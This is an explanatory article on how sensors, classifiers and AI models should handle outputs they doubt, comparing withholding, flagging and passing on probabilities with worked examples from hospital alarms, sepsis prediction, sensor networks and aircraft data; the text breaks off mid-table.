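# When an AI system should withhold, flag or explain its own sensor or classifier output

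## Three things a system can do with an output it doubts

Many warnings and measurements reach people through a chain of devices and programs. A sensor turns something in the world into a signal. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, turns the signal into a result such as "alarm" or "no alarm". The result goes to an operator, who must act on it or dismiss it, or to another machine that takes the next step. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, aircraft instruments and missile-warning satellites work this way. Here, "component" means any sensor, classifier or model whose output feeds a later step in such a chain.

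Engineers can build checks that catch some of a component's mistakes. They must also decide what the component should do when a check rates an output as probably wrong. It can withhold the output, pass it on with a warning, or pass it on with the information the operator would need to judge it. Saying that a system "doubts" its output means only that such a check has rated the output as probably wrong.

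In a bedside heart monitor, for example, electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, and software searches the trace for the spike that each heartbeat produces. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* defines asystole, a stopped heart, as at least four seconds without a spike. When the software detects asystole, an alarm sounds, and a nurse goes to the bed and either starts resuscitation or finds that the patient is fine. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* points out that the software also finds no heartbeats when electrodes fall off, which can cause a false alarm.

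Real hospital alarm systems have more stages than this. The International Electrotechnical Commission's medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8 (2020), names three functions. A source initiates an alarm condition, an integrator combines and routes them from several sources, and a communicator produces the sound or light that reaches the operator. A doubtful output can be lost at any of these stages.

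### Withholding, flagging and adding context

A system withholds an output when it does not pass it on, whether or not the receiver learns of this. It flags an output when it passes it on with a warning that it may be invalid or unreliable. It adds context when it passes the output on with the information needed to judge it, such as a probability or what other sensors show. In the case of the flat heart trace, a monitor that withholds sounds no asystole alarm. A monitor that flags sounds the alarm and lights a "check electrodes" sign. A monitor that adds context shows the patient's blood-pressure wave, still pulsing, next to the flat line. The pressure wave is evidence the nurse can use to judge the output, whereas the sign gives the monitor's own judgment.

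Flagging is ordinary practice in medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that a pulse oximeter (a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin) indicate when its signal is inadequate. If the device updates its readings less often than every 30 seconds, the FDA also recommends marking those that are no longer current, which would otherwise look the same as current ones.

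A system can withhold an output in two ways. In declared abstention, the component gives no result and makes that visible, for example by displaying "no reading". In silent dropping, it discards the result and shows nothing. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) formalizes declared abstention by adding an extra label, "reject", to the answers a classifier can give. Operators take silence from an alarm system to mean that nothing is wrong, so a component that silently drops a doubtful "alarm" has in effect reported "no alarm".

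The IEC standard already treats one kind of silence as a danger. If a communications link fails in a hospital system that delivers alarms, the failure must trigger an alarm at every relevant communicator. A remote device that cannot meet this rule, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning not to rely on it to receive alarms. The rule covers broken links, not doubtful outputs, but in both cases a nurse who hears no alarm cannot tell whether the patient has no problem or the system is not reporting one.

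A system can withhold a doubtful output silently and briefly. *A.1 General guidance*, the annex that gives the reasons behind the IEC alarm standard, suggests delaying an alarm to make sure that the condition behind it persists. The delay screens out a momentary glitch without telling anyone, but a lasting emergency still triggers the alarm, a few seconds late. The annex also suggests showing a visible symbol on the alarm system when its algorithm cannot classify the data.

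Machine-learning researchers study abstention under the name selective prediction, a method that shows a model's prediction only where it is reliable enough by some measure. In the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a classifier $f$ comes with a selector $g$, which equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Usually the selector compares an uncertainty score with a cut-off. Two quantities describe the result:

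$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = E[\,\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1\,]$$

Coverage is the share of cases on which the model gives an answer. Selective risk is the average loss $\ell$ on those cases, or their error rate if every error counts as 1. A stricter cut-off can lower the risk, but it reduces coverage. Selective risk leaves out every case on which the system abstained, so a system can have a very low selective risk while leaving the hard cases to someone else or, if it drops them silently, leaving them unhandled.

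Coverage can fall very low. In *Evaluation of a Novel Ear Pulse Oximeter*, the device automatically rejected 77.2% of its measurements in healthy volunteers and 46.9% in patients because of poor signal quality, leaving coverage of about 23% and 53%. The investigators took the high rejection rate as validation of their quality check, which seems generous, since the rate doesn't show how many of the rejected readings were bad. They also found a technical defect in the optical earpiece, and such defects are much easier to notice when the system records every rejection.

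### Three grounds for doubt

A hardware fault means the sensor or its wiring is not measuring what it should. Designers look for such faults with plausibility checks, which test whether an output fits physical limits, other sensors or past data. The oximeter in *Accuracy of a New Pulse Oximetry in Detection of Arterial Oxygen Saturation* first checks that the average red and infrared light levels lie in an expected range, then that the pulsing part of each signal does, and finally that the two pulsing parts rise and fall together. It also excludes periods of movement. *Lightweight physiologic sensor performance during pre-hospital care delivered by ambulance clinicians* reports that motion mixes blood from the veins into the measurement, which tends to lower the reading and set off false alarms.

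Low model confidence means that the classifier's scores do not clearly favour one answer, even though the sensor may be working properly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two conditions that call for abstention. Ambiguous cases lie where the categories overlap, such as a heart rhythm that two cardiologists might label differently. Novel cases, which other researchers call unfamiliar or out-of-distribution inputs, lie where the training data had few examples or none, such as a newborn's heart trace given to a model trained on adults. A common confidence score, the highest probability that the model assigns to any category, works well for ambiguous cases but is not guaranteed to drop for novel ones.

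Finally, an output can conflict with other knowledge: with a second sensor, with physics, or with the record of how often such events happen.

The fallen electrode shows that some of these grounds for doubt can be present without others. The fault is in the hardware, yet the flat line is about as clear an input as a classifier ever gets and fully satisfies the four-second rule, so a check for low confidence would never catch the error. The conflict with the pulsing pressure wave does catch it, which is why *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms* calls for simultaneous analysis of additional signals. A conflict alone shows only that one of the two signals is misleading. Here it is fairly easy to tell which one, because a loose sensor does not readily imitate a regular pulse.

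### False alarms, misses and thresholds

A false alarm is a warning given when the event is absent, and a miss is the absence of a warning when the event is present. *A.1 General guidance* treats both as potentially hazardous, but a designer cannot simply minimise both, because most alarms depend on a threshold. The international standard for pulse oximeters, ISO (2026), defines an alarm limit as the threshold that an alarm system uses to determine an alarm condition. If the asystole limit is shortened from four seconds to two, the monitor detects a stopped heart sooner but also sounds for more pauses and loose wires. A ten-second limit reduces false alarms but delays the nurse's arrival.

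The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of events a detector catches against the share of non-events that trigger an alarm. It runs from a detector that never sounds, with no false alarms and no catches, to one that always sounds. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and only better information raises the curve. Withholding weak alarms based on the same signal and score therefore only raises the threshold, while checking them against blood pressure adds information and makes a better detector.

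Some components give a probability rather than just an alarm. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event occurs, so that about 70 of every 100 alarms marked "70%" are real. Calibrated probabilities let the operator set the threshold to suit the stakes.

### Why an implausible alarm is usually false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of events and raises a false alarm on 1% of non-events, and the event occurs in one case in 10,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculates how many alarms are real for a medical test with these figures. The results for a million cases are as follows.

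| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098$$

The detector is good, but its false alarms far outnumber its true ones because non-events far outnumber events. Forgetting this is called the base-rate fallacy. If the event occurred in one case in 100, half of the same detector's alarms would be real. If it occurred in one case in a million, about one alarm in 10,000 would be. An "implausible" alarm is usually an alarm for a rare event, so it is usually false even when the equipment is working properly.

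A detector's calibration also depends on the base rate. If this detector is trained on data in which half the cases are events, 99% is the correct probability for it to state with an alarm on such data. When the same detector is used unchanged on a ward where the event occurs in one case in 10,000, alarms with a stated probability of 99% will be right about 1% of the time.

Axelsson was concerned with software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, with about twenty affected by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% at the same false alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms are still real. At one false alarm per thousand records, only about 2% are real even if it catches every intrusion, so the false alarm rate matters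 far more than the catch rate. Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped caring by that point. The IEC standard calls this alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action.

A system should not discard an alarm just because it is probably false. A rule that dismisses every alarm in the table would be right 99 times in 100, but it would detect nothing. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning false in 1983, but one correct dismissal doesn't show that dismissing every alarm is a good policy. An alarm raises the chance of an event from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, while a case without an alarm has a chance of about 1 in a million. Since there are 101 false alarms for each true one, checking every alarm is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a wasted check. Sending a nurse to the bedside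 easily meets that condition. Launching missiles on the strength of the alarm alone would not, because acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic.

A second source of evidence works better than a blanket rule. If the patient has a second, equally accurate detector whose errors are independent of the first's, and both sound, the chance of a real event rises to about 50%. If the second stays quiet, the chance falls back to its original 1 in 10,000. These figures require independent errors, which two detectors that share a cable do not have.

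Automatic filters fall somewhere between these cases, and their results show how discarding doubtful alarms can lose real ones. In 2015 a public competition asked entrants to separate true from false heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winners suppressed 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones. With 30 more seconds of data, the figures were 80% and 1%. As an illustration, if the faster filter were applied to the table above, false alarms would drop from 9,999 to about 1,200, and the share of real alarms would rise from 1% to 7%. Misses would rise from one to about nine. The eight additional missed events would be among some 8,800 discarded alarms, which nobody would check if the filter dropped them silently.

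How much information is lost by discarding an output depends on why the system doubts it. A detached electrode gives a flat line whether or not the heart is beating, so deleting the reading loses nothing as long as the nurse learns that the patient is now unmonitored. But an alarm that is merely improbable carries a great deal of information, and deleting it hides the rare event the detector was installed to find.

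There are three positions on what a component should do with an output it doubts. The first is that it should withhold the output and report that it has abstained. The second is that it should pass on every output, marked with its level of doubt. The third is that it may suppress an alarm, meaning block one the system would otherwise have given, but only under published rules that operators can see being applied. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether a system can tell that its own output is wrong, how false alarms affect the people who receive them, and how people make decisions when a system abstains or states its doubt. They also disagree about what happens when operators cannot see a suppression, and whether anyone downstream has the means and time to check an alert or retract it.

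## The case for withholding doubtful outputs

Engineers who favour withholding argue that a missing output is easier to deal with than a wrong one. A nurse who sees "no reading" knows to look for another source, whereas a plausible wrong number gives the nurse no reason to look. An early, careful version of this argument comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that designs computers to keep working when parts break.

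### Halting instead of giving a wrong result

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible, so it gives a correct result or none. Suppose several computers run the same program and one of them may break. If a broken computer can produce wrong results, the system needs three copies, because when only two disagree, nobody can tell which is right. Two copies are enough if a broken computer always halts, since any result that appears is correct. In general, surviving $k$ failures takes $2k+1$ copies when failures can produce wrong results and $k+1$ when they produce none.

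Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, gives a fail-stop processor three properties. It halts instead of passing on an erroneous result, other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another processor can take over its work. Schneider added the last two because halting alone is not enough in a system that must produce its outputs on time. They also make halting very different from silently dropping a result.

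A fail-silent unit stops sending when it fails. In *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment*, Kottke and Steininger (2004) discuss the common way to build one, in which a second processor checks the first and a disagreement between them cuts off the output. They point out that a fault affecting both processors in the same way may lead them to agree on a wrong result. Receivers have to infer from a missed deadline that the unit has stopped. Schneider warns that this works only if the receivers' clocks are synchronised, because otherwise two receivers can disagree about whether a third unit has halted.

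Schneider also notes that real hardware can only approximate a fail-stop processor, because a finite number of failures could disable every error detector in it. His own design, when built to withstand one failure, loses all its guarantees if there are two. It runs a copy of the program on each of two processors and stores the results on three. The storage processors halt the program when they receive different storage requests from the two copies.

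This method catches broken machines but not a working classifier that misclassifies a difficult heart trace, because an identical second copy would make the same error. Supporters of withholding rely on probabilities for that kind of doubt.

### Putting a price on abstention

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for deciding which cases a pattern-recognition system should reject. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) gives the rule that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

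To apply it to an alarm, suppose that a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1 and a human check costs 0.5. Correct answers cost nothing, and the check always finds the truth. If $p$ is the probability of the event given the signal, the expected costs are

$$C_{\text{silent}} = 100p, \qquad C_{\text{alarm}} = 1-p, \qquad C_{\text{check}} = 0.5$$

Silence has a lower expected loss than a check when $p$ is below 0.5% ($100p < 0.5$), and an alarm does when $p$ is above 50% ($1-p < 0.5$). Between those limits, the system should refer the case to a person.

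| Event probability | Silent | Alarm | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.50 | Silent |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Check |
| 30% | 30.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Check |
| 80% | 80.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Alarm |

The range is lopsided because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. The range narrows as the loss from making a check increases, and it disappears when that loss reaches about 0.99. The system should then sound the alarm whenever $p$ exceeds 1 in 101 and otherwise stay silent.

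Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, prove that the probabilities at which a system should abstain always form one unbroken range, even with much more general loss functions. The expected loss of the better answer, silence or alarm, is the lower of two straight lines, so it rises to one peak and then falls as the probability increases. The expected loss of abstaining is also a straight line, so it can be lower than that of the better answer over only one range.

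Abstention reduces loss the most when dismissing an alarm and treating it as real have equal expected losses. Axelsson's detector, whose alarms are real just under 1% of the time, is almost exactly at that point. Dismissing all 10,098 of its alarms would give a loss of 9,900 from the 99 missed events, treating them all as real would give 9,999, and checking them all would give 5,049. With these losses, Chow's rule never discards an alarm from this detector, so it supports referring doubtful cases to a person much more than it supports silence.

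Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose a designer lowers the highest error risk the system tolerates from 10% to 8%, and the system then rejects another 5% of all cases. Each of those cases had an error risk between 8% and 10%, so the overall error rate falls by between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points. A hospital could add up such steps to estimate its error rate without learning the true diagnoses, provided the system's probabilities are right.

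### Giving up coverage to reduce errors

Often nobody can quantify the burden of a check. The designer can instead fix an acceptable error rate and accept whatever coverage results. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this trade-off in 2010 in foundational work on selective prediction. Suppose a classifier receives 700 easy cases, of which it gets 1% wrong, and 300 hard ones, of which it gets 20% wrong. If it answers all 1,000, it makes 67 errors. If it abstains on the hard cases, coverage falls to 70% and the error rate on the cases it answers is 1%. But 60 of the 67 errors were among the hard cases, which someone else must now handle.

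One way to build such a system is to combine two classifiers, an approach Casacuberta and Kanade take from earlier work by Kalai, Kanade and Mansour. One classifier almost never raises a false alarm but misses more cases, and the other almost never misses a case but raises more false alarms. The system answers when the two agree and abstains when they disagree. Casacuberta and Kanade also note a finding that some forms of selective classification widen the differences in performance between groups of people. Their own method limits how often the system abstains within each group as well as overall.

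Conformal prediction makes the decision by comparing a new case with stored cases whose true answers are known.

1. Choose a score that measures how atypical a case is within a set of cases.
2. Provisionally treat the new case as an event, and score it alongside the stored events.
3. Find the share of stored events that are at least as atypical as the new case. This share is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is 5% or less, rule out "event".
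5. Do the same with the stored non-events, to see whether "no event" can be ruled out.

If the method rules out one of the two possible answers, the system gives the other. If it rules out neither, the case is ambiguous, and if it rules out both, the case is unfamiliar. The method rules out the true answer only about 5% of the time, but this figure holds only if new cases come from the same population as the stored ones. It is also an average over all cases, so the error rate can be much higher for a particular kind of patient.

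Developers can train language models to abstain by building Chow's penalties for errors and abstentions into the reward. If a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, a guess never scores lower than an abstention, so the training encourages guessing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies the conformal approach to the same problem.

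### Sensors that send only informative readings

Sensors in a network can also withhold readings to save bandwidth. *A Low Communication Rate Scheme for Distributed Detection* (Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom, 1993) considers sensors that continually test many small regions, most of them obviously empty. Sending every "no" wastes bandwidth and processing time at the fusion centre, the computer that combines the reports. Their *Censoring sensors* (1996) develops a scheme for each sensor to send only the observations it rates as informative, so that the network detects as well as it can within a limit on communication.

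The scheme works because the fusion centre is programmed with the rule and can treat silence as evidence. Suppose a sensor stays silent in 99% of the periods when its region is empty and in 1% of the periods when a target is present. Silence then divides the odds of a target by 99. If the radio link is also down 10% of the time, the sensor will be silent in about 99% of empty periods and 11% of periods with a target, so silence divides the odds by only about 9. A fusion centre that does not account for link failures will therefore estimate the odds of a target as about eleven times too low. A regular "still working" message, sent whether or not there is anything to report, would remove most of this error.

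Silence can also mean that a sensor's evidence is inconclusive. In the design of Seddik, Sultan and El-Sherif, each sensor sends only a yes or no, and stays silent when its evidence falls between two thresholds. They show that this can reduce the fusion centre's errors even when there is enough power and capacity for every sensor to transmit. For example, if one sensor is right 95% of the time and two others are guessing, a majority vote is right only 72.5% of the time. If the two guessing sensors stay silent, the result is right 95% of the time.

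Withholding doubtful outputs improves accuracy because a bare yes or no does not show how good the evidence is. If the sensors could also send their level of doubt, the fusion centre could give the guesses no weight, and withholding them would no longer improve accuracy. The receiver also has to know whether silence means that the region is clearly empty or that the sensor cannot tell, since the two call for different responses.

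### Filtering heart alarms in intensive care

The 2015 competition on false heart-rhythm alarms tested withholding on real hospital data. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and about 64% turned out to be false. The entrants' programs could use the heart trace and other signals, such as blood pressure. The organisers ran them on 500 alarms that the entrants had not seen and scored them with the formula

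$$\text{score} = \frac{100\,(TP+TN)}{TP+TN+FP+5\,FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true alarms kept, $TN$ the false alarms suppressed, $FP$ the false alarms kept and $FN$ the true alarms suppressed. The factor of five penalises suppressing a true alarm. A program that suppressed none of the hidden alarms would score about 31, and one that suppressed all of them would score about 30. The winner in the real-time event, where programs saw only the data from before the alarm, scored 81.

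At that score, the winning filter removed about 302 of the 343 false alarms and lost about 13 of the 157 true ones. If nobody ever sees the suppressed alarms, this is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the filter would be worse than no filter. Treating a miss as only five times as bad as a false alarm seems too low when the miss could be a stopped heart.

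The program that won the second event did better with 30 more seconds of data, losing 1% of the true alarms instead of 6% and removing 80% of the false ones instead of 77%. By the same calculation, the filter with the extra data is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 175 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure is uncertain because only 250 of the hidden recordings included the extra seconds, and the 1% loss is probably a single true alarm. Clifford and colleagues suggested that the result might justify reconsidering the industry's limit on alarm delay, which was then 10 seconds from the event.

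Performance also varied with the type of alarm. *False alarm reduction in critical care*, a 2016 editorial by Clifford et al., reports that the best results after the competition ranged from 100% for an extremely fast heart rate to 76.7% for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. Ventricular tachycardia accounted for 47% of the alarms, so a hospital that filtered only the rhythms the programs handled well would leave almost half of its alarms unfiltered. More recently, *Deep Learning Based Classification of True/False Arrhythmia Alarms* (Boynton and Lee, 2021) reports a method that classifies alarms almost as soon as they begin, with accuracy well above the previous best of about 85%.

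The competition had no "uncertain" category, but if a program produced no output, the organisers counted the alarm as true. This is the safe default for a filter placed after an alarm, because the alarm still sounds if the filter fails or abstains. Withholding the filter's verdict and withholding the alarm have opposite effects, and a designer who makes every component in the chain "fail silent" could easily confuse them.

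The test alarms were also at least five minutes apart, so the programs never had to handle a run of related alarms. On the competition's official page, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), the organisers warn that a filter that learns from a patient's earlier alarms could carry its mistakes from one alarm to the next.

### A sepsis model that can abstain

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Before it gives a score, a conformal test compares the patient's data with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the p-value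 is 5% or less against both sets, the model treats the case as unfamiliar, labels it "indeterminate" and gives no score. It still scores ambiguous cases, in which the patient resembles both sets.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on records from two hospital systems. It abstained on 14% to 28% of the hourly windows of patients without sepsis, depending on the hospital and unit, and on 7% to 14% of the windows in which sepsis was approaching. These rates are above the 5% that the test would produce if the stored examples were typical patients, probably because the developers chose the examples partly for the completeness of their data. Many ordinary patients have gaps in their records and so do not resemble the examples. In the median patient group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis received no score in any relevant window.

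At the hospital system that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a plain neural network. This reduction cannot be credited to abstention alone, because COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, which the plain network did not do. In intensive care, the share of alarms that were real rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Such a small rise is hard to reconcile with the large fall in false alarms, unless true alarms also fell or the two figures count alarms differently.

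UC San Diego then put the model into use in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. When a score crossed the threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The model produced about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses answered more than half of them with "will notify MD immediately" and left about 6% unanswered.

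After the launch, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends predicted 11.4% without the alert, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference is about 22 lives in five months. However, the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The investigators did not assign patients at random and had no comparison department during the same months. They also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

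Even if the whole benefit is real, it came from the complete programme, which included the risk score, staff training, frequent feedback and an alert designed with the nurses. The study is reasonable evidence that a model that abstains can be part of a useful warning system. But it provides very little evidence of how much the abstention contributes, because nobody tested the same alert with the "indeterminate" label switched off.

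### Mismeasured doubt and unanswered referrals

Chow's rule requires the true probability of the event, but a classifier only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. In its tests on remote-sensing images, using a separate threshold for each category worked better.

With the costs used above, errors in the estimate matter far more at the lower threshold. If the classifier estimates 60% when the truth is 40%, the system sounds an alarm at an expected cost of 0.6, when a check would have cost 0.5. If it estimates 0.4% when the truth is 5%, the system stays silent at an expected cost of 5, ten times the cost of a check. Low estimates are also the hardest to verify. To be 95% confident that the event rate in a group of cases is below 0.5%, an investigator needs to find no events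 in about 600 of them. If the system stays silent on such cases, people may never follow them up.

The other assumption is that somebody handles the case. Suppose that one referral in ten goes unanswered and the event, if there is one, is missed. The expected cost of a referral is then no longer 0.5 but

$$C_{\text{refer}} = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 100p = 0.45 + 10p$$

The lower threshold stays at 0.5%, but the upper one falls from 50% to 5%. The system should now raise an immediate alarm for a case with a 30% chance of being an emergency, which it should have referred when every referral was checked. Casacuberta and Kanade's version of the rule allows for this because the penalty for abstaining can depend on whether the event is real. A designer still has to find out how many referrals go unanswered, which depends on staffing and workload as much as on the classifier.

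COMPOSER shows how easily this step can remain undefined. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. In the emergency departments, the alert appeared only for high scores, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate cases. If there was none, a nurse would see the same thing for a patient the model could not assess as for one it rated low-risk. Hourly repetition offers some protection, because new measurements can allow the model to score a case that was indeterminate. Shashikumar and colleagues also suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that too much missing data, for example, would prompt staff to order more laboratory tests.

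## The case for passing every output on, marked with its doubt

When a model gives no score for a patient, the nurse loses whatever the model had worked out about that patient. Supporters of passing every output on argue that this loss is usually unnecessary, because a component can send its result marked with how doubtful it is, and the person or program receiving it can decide whether to use it.

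### Why more evidence cannot hurt an ideal decision maker

The mathematical basis for this position is a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that ranks sources of evidence, which statisticians call experiments. Kosenko (2021) defines an experiment as a random mapping from states of the world to signals. A heart monitor is an experiment in this sense, because it sounds an alarm with one probability when the heart has stopped and another when it has not.

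Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone could produce B's signals from A's alone, by merging or randomly altering them. In matrix form this is $B = \Gamma A$, where $A$ and $B$ hold the probability of each signal in each state, and $\Gamma$ holds the probability of turning each of A's signals into each of B's. By Blackwell's theorem, B is a garbling of A exactly when everyone who maximises expected utility does at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision and the stakes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the result to experiments with any number of outcomes.

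Half of the theorem is easy to see. Anyone who has A's signals can generate B's from them and act as they would have with B, so they can do at least as well with A as with B. An alarm that sounds only above 50% is a garbling of the probability behind it, since anyone who sees "30%" can tell that the alarm would have stayed silent.

Suppose a component puts the probability of an event at 30% and drops the result because it is under 50%. The operator has an independent reading that is five times likelier if the event is real. Multiplying the odds by five gives

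$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 5 = \frac{15}{7}, \qquad P(\text{event}) = \frac{15}{15+7} \approx 68\%$$

An operator who acts on any estimate above 50% should act on this estimate, but won't if the component has withheld it. The size of the loss depends on how often such cases arise. Suppose the component's estimates are calibrated and it sorts 1,000 cases into three groups.

| Component's estimate | Cases | Real events | Probability after a positive second reading |
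|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 850 | 17 | 9% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 68% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 95% |

Suppose the operator also has a second reading, which is positive for half of the real events and a tenth of the non-events. If the component reports only the 80% cases, the operator cannot tell the other two groups apart. Together they contain 47 events in 950 cases, so an unreported case has about a 5% chance of being a real event, and a positive second reading raises that only to 21%. The operator dismisses them all, missing 47 events, and acts on the 80% cases, 10 of which are false alarms. If the component instead sends every estimate, the operator can also act on the 22 cases in the middle group with a positive second reading, 15 of which are real. Total mistakes fall from 57 to 49, with 15 fewer misses and seven more false alarms.

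Abstaining openly would work equally well here if it covered only the middle group, because the operator could then read "no answer" as "30%". Blackwell's theorem is therefore a strong argument against silently dropping outputs and against bare yes-or-no alarms, but a much weaker one against a narrow, open abstention.

Combining evidence can be valuable even when each piece is useless alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a very rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain probability. The doctor's evidence and an AI system's may each be too weak to reach that probability, but together they may justify treatment.

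Some evidence suggests that people and models have different information to combine. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares human judgments with the outputs of several image-recognition models. Every model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions left unused, and the human decisions also contained information that the models lacked. These figures measure what an ideal user could gain, which may be much more than real people would.

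Eichberger and Pasichnichenko point out in *Value of Partial Information* (2025) that the theorem also assumes the user knows how the signals arise. If the component outputs "30%" when the event is real in only 3% of such cases, the operator will calculate a probability of 68% after a positive reading, when the true figure is about 13%. An estimate is therefore safe to pass on only if the operator knows how reliable it is.

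### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) make a related argument about networks. They hold that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end of a communication system. Their main example is copying a file between two computers. The network can check each packet, or small block of data, but a disk fault, a memory error or a software bug can also damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the whole file) and compare it with the original's. Once it does this, better checks inside the network only reduce how often the copy has to be repeated.

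A network at MIT checked packets on each link but not while they were stored in the gateways, the computers that joined the links. Programmers assumed the network was reliable. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million, and over time this corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

The argument for passing on every output in a warning system is that a program between the sensor and the operator often has too little information to judge what it filters. In the worked example, the component had neither the operator's second reading nor any measure of how bad a miss would be. Such a program may also serve users with different needs. A nurse may want to hear about any possible cardiac arrest, while a researcher using the same monitor may want only clean heart traces, so no single cut-off suits both.

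Saltzer and colleagues give a case in which passing on damaged data is better than repairing it. During a live phone call, waiting for the network to resend a damaged packet disrupts the conversation, so it is better to play the slightly damaged sound. The listener can ask the speaker to repeat anything unclear. With a recorded message, the listener cannot ask for a repeat and a short delay does little harm, so the network should take the time to deliver an accurate copy.

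The analogy with warning systems fails when the operator has nothing like a checksum. With a checksum, a computer can tell almost for certain whether a file arrived intact, and it can request another copy because the sender still has the original. A nurse has no such test for a heart alarm and may be no better at judging it than the filter was. The same heartbeat also can't be measured again a minute later. That strengthens the case for keeping doubtful readings, since a discarded one may be lost for good.

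A sensor is also one of the ends in the end-to-end argument, and its circuits may detect a loose contact or a failing power supply that nobody could infer from the reading alone. The argument is therefore a good reason for a sensor to flag its output, but it doesn't justify an operator ignoring the flag.

Saltzer and colleagues do allow checks in the middle of a network to save effort. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only 37% of the time, so early checks avoid much repeated copying. They call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule". A hospital could similarly use a filter to sort alarms for the nurse, as long as patients' safety does not depend on every deletion being right.

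### Status codes in aircraft data

Aircraft designers have marked doubtful data for decades. ARINC 429, a standard first released in 1978, defines how electronic units on commercial aircraft send each other data. According to AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019), each message is usually a single 32-bit word. Eight bits label the type of data, such as airspeed, 19 normally hold the value, and two more, the sign/status matrix, can show whether the value is valid. One sender can supply up to 20 receivers, which do not normally acknowledge what they receive, so the sender cannot adapt a word to each receiver's needs.

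*In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on a 2008 accident, explains how the Airbus A330 uses these codes. The last column of the table gives the consequence for a program that receives the word.

| Status | Meaning | What the receiving program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The sender detected no problem | Use the value, after comparing it with other sources if an error would be dangerous |
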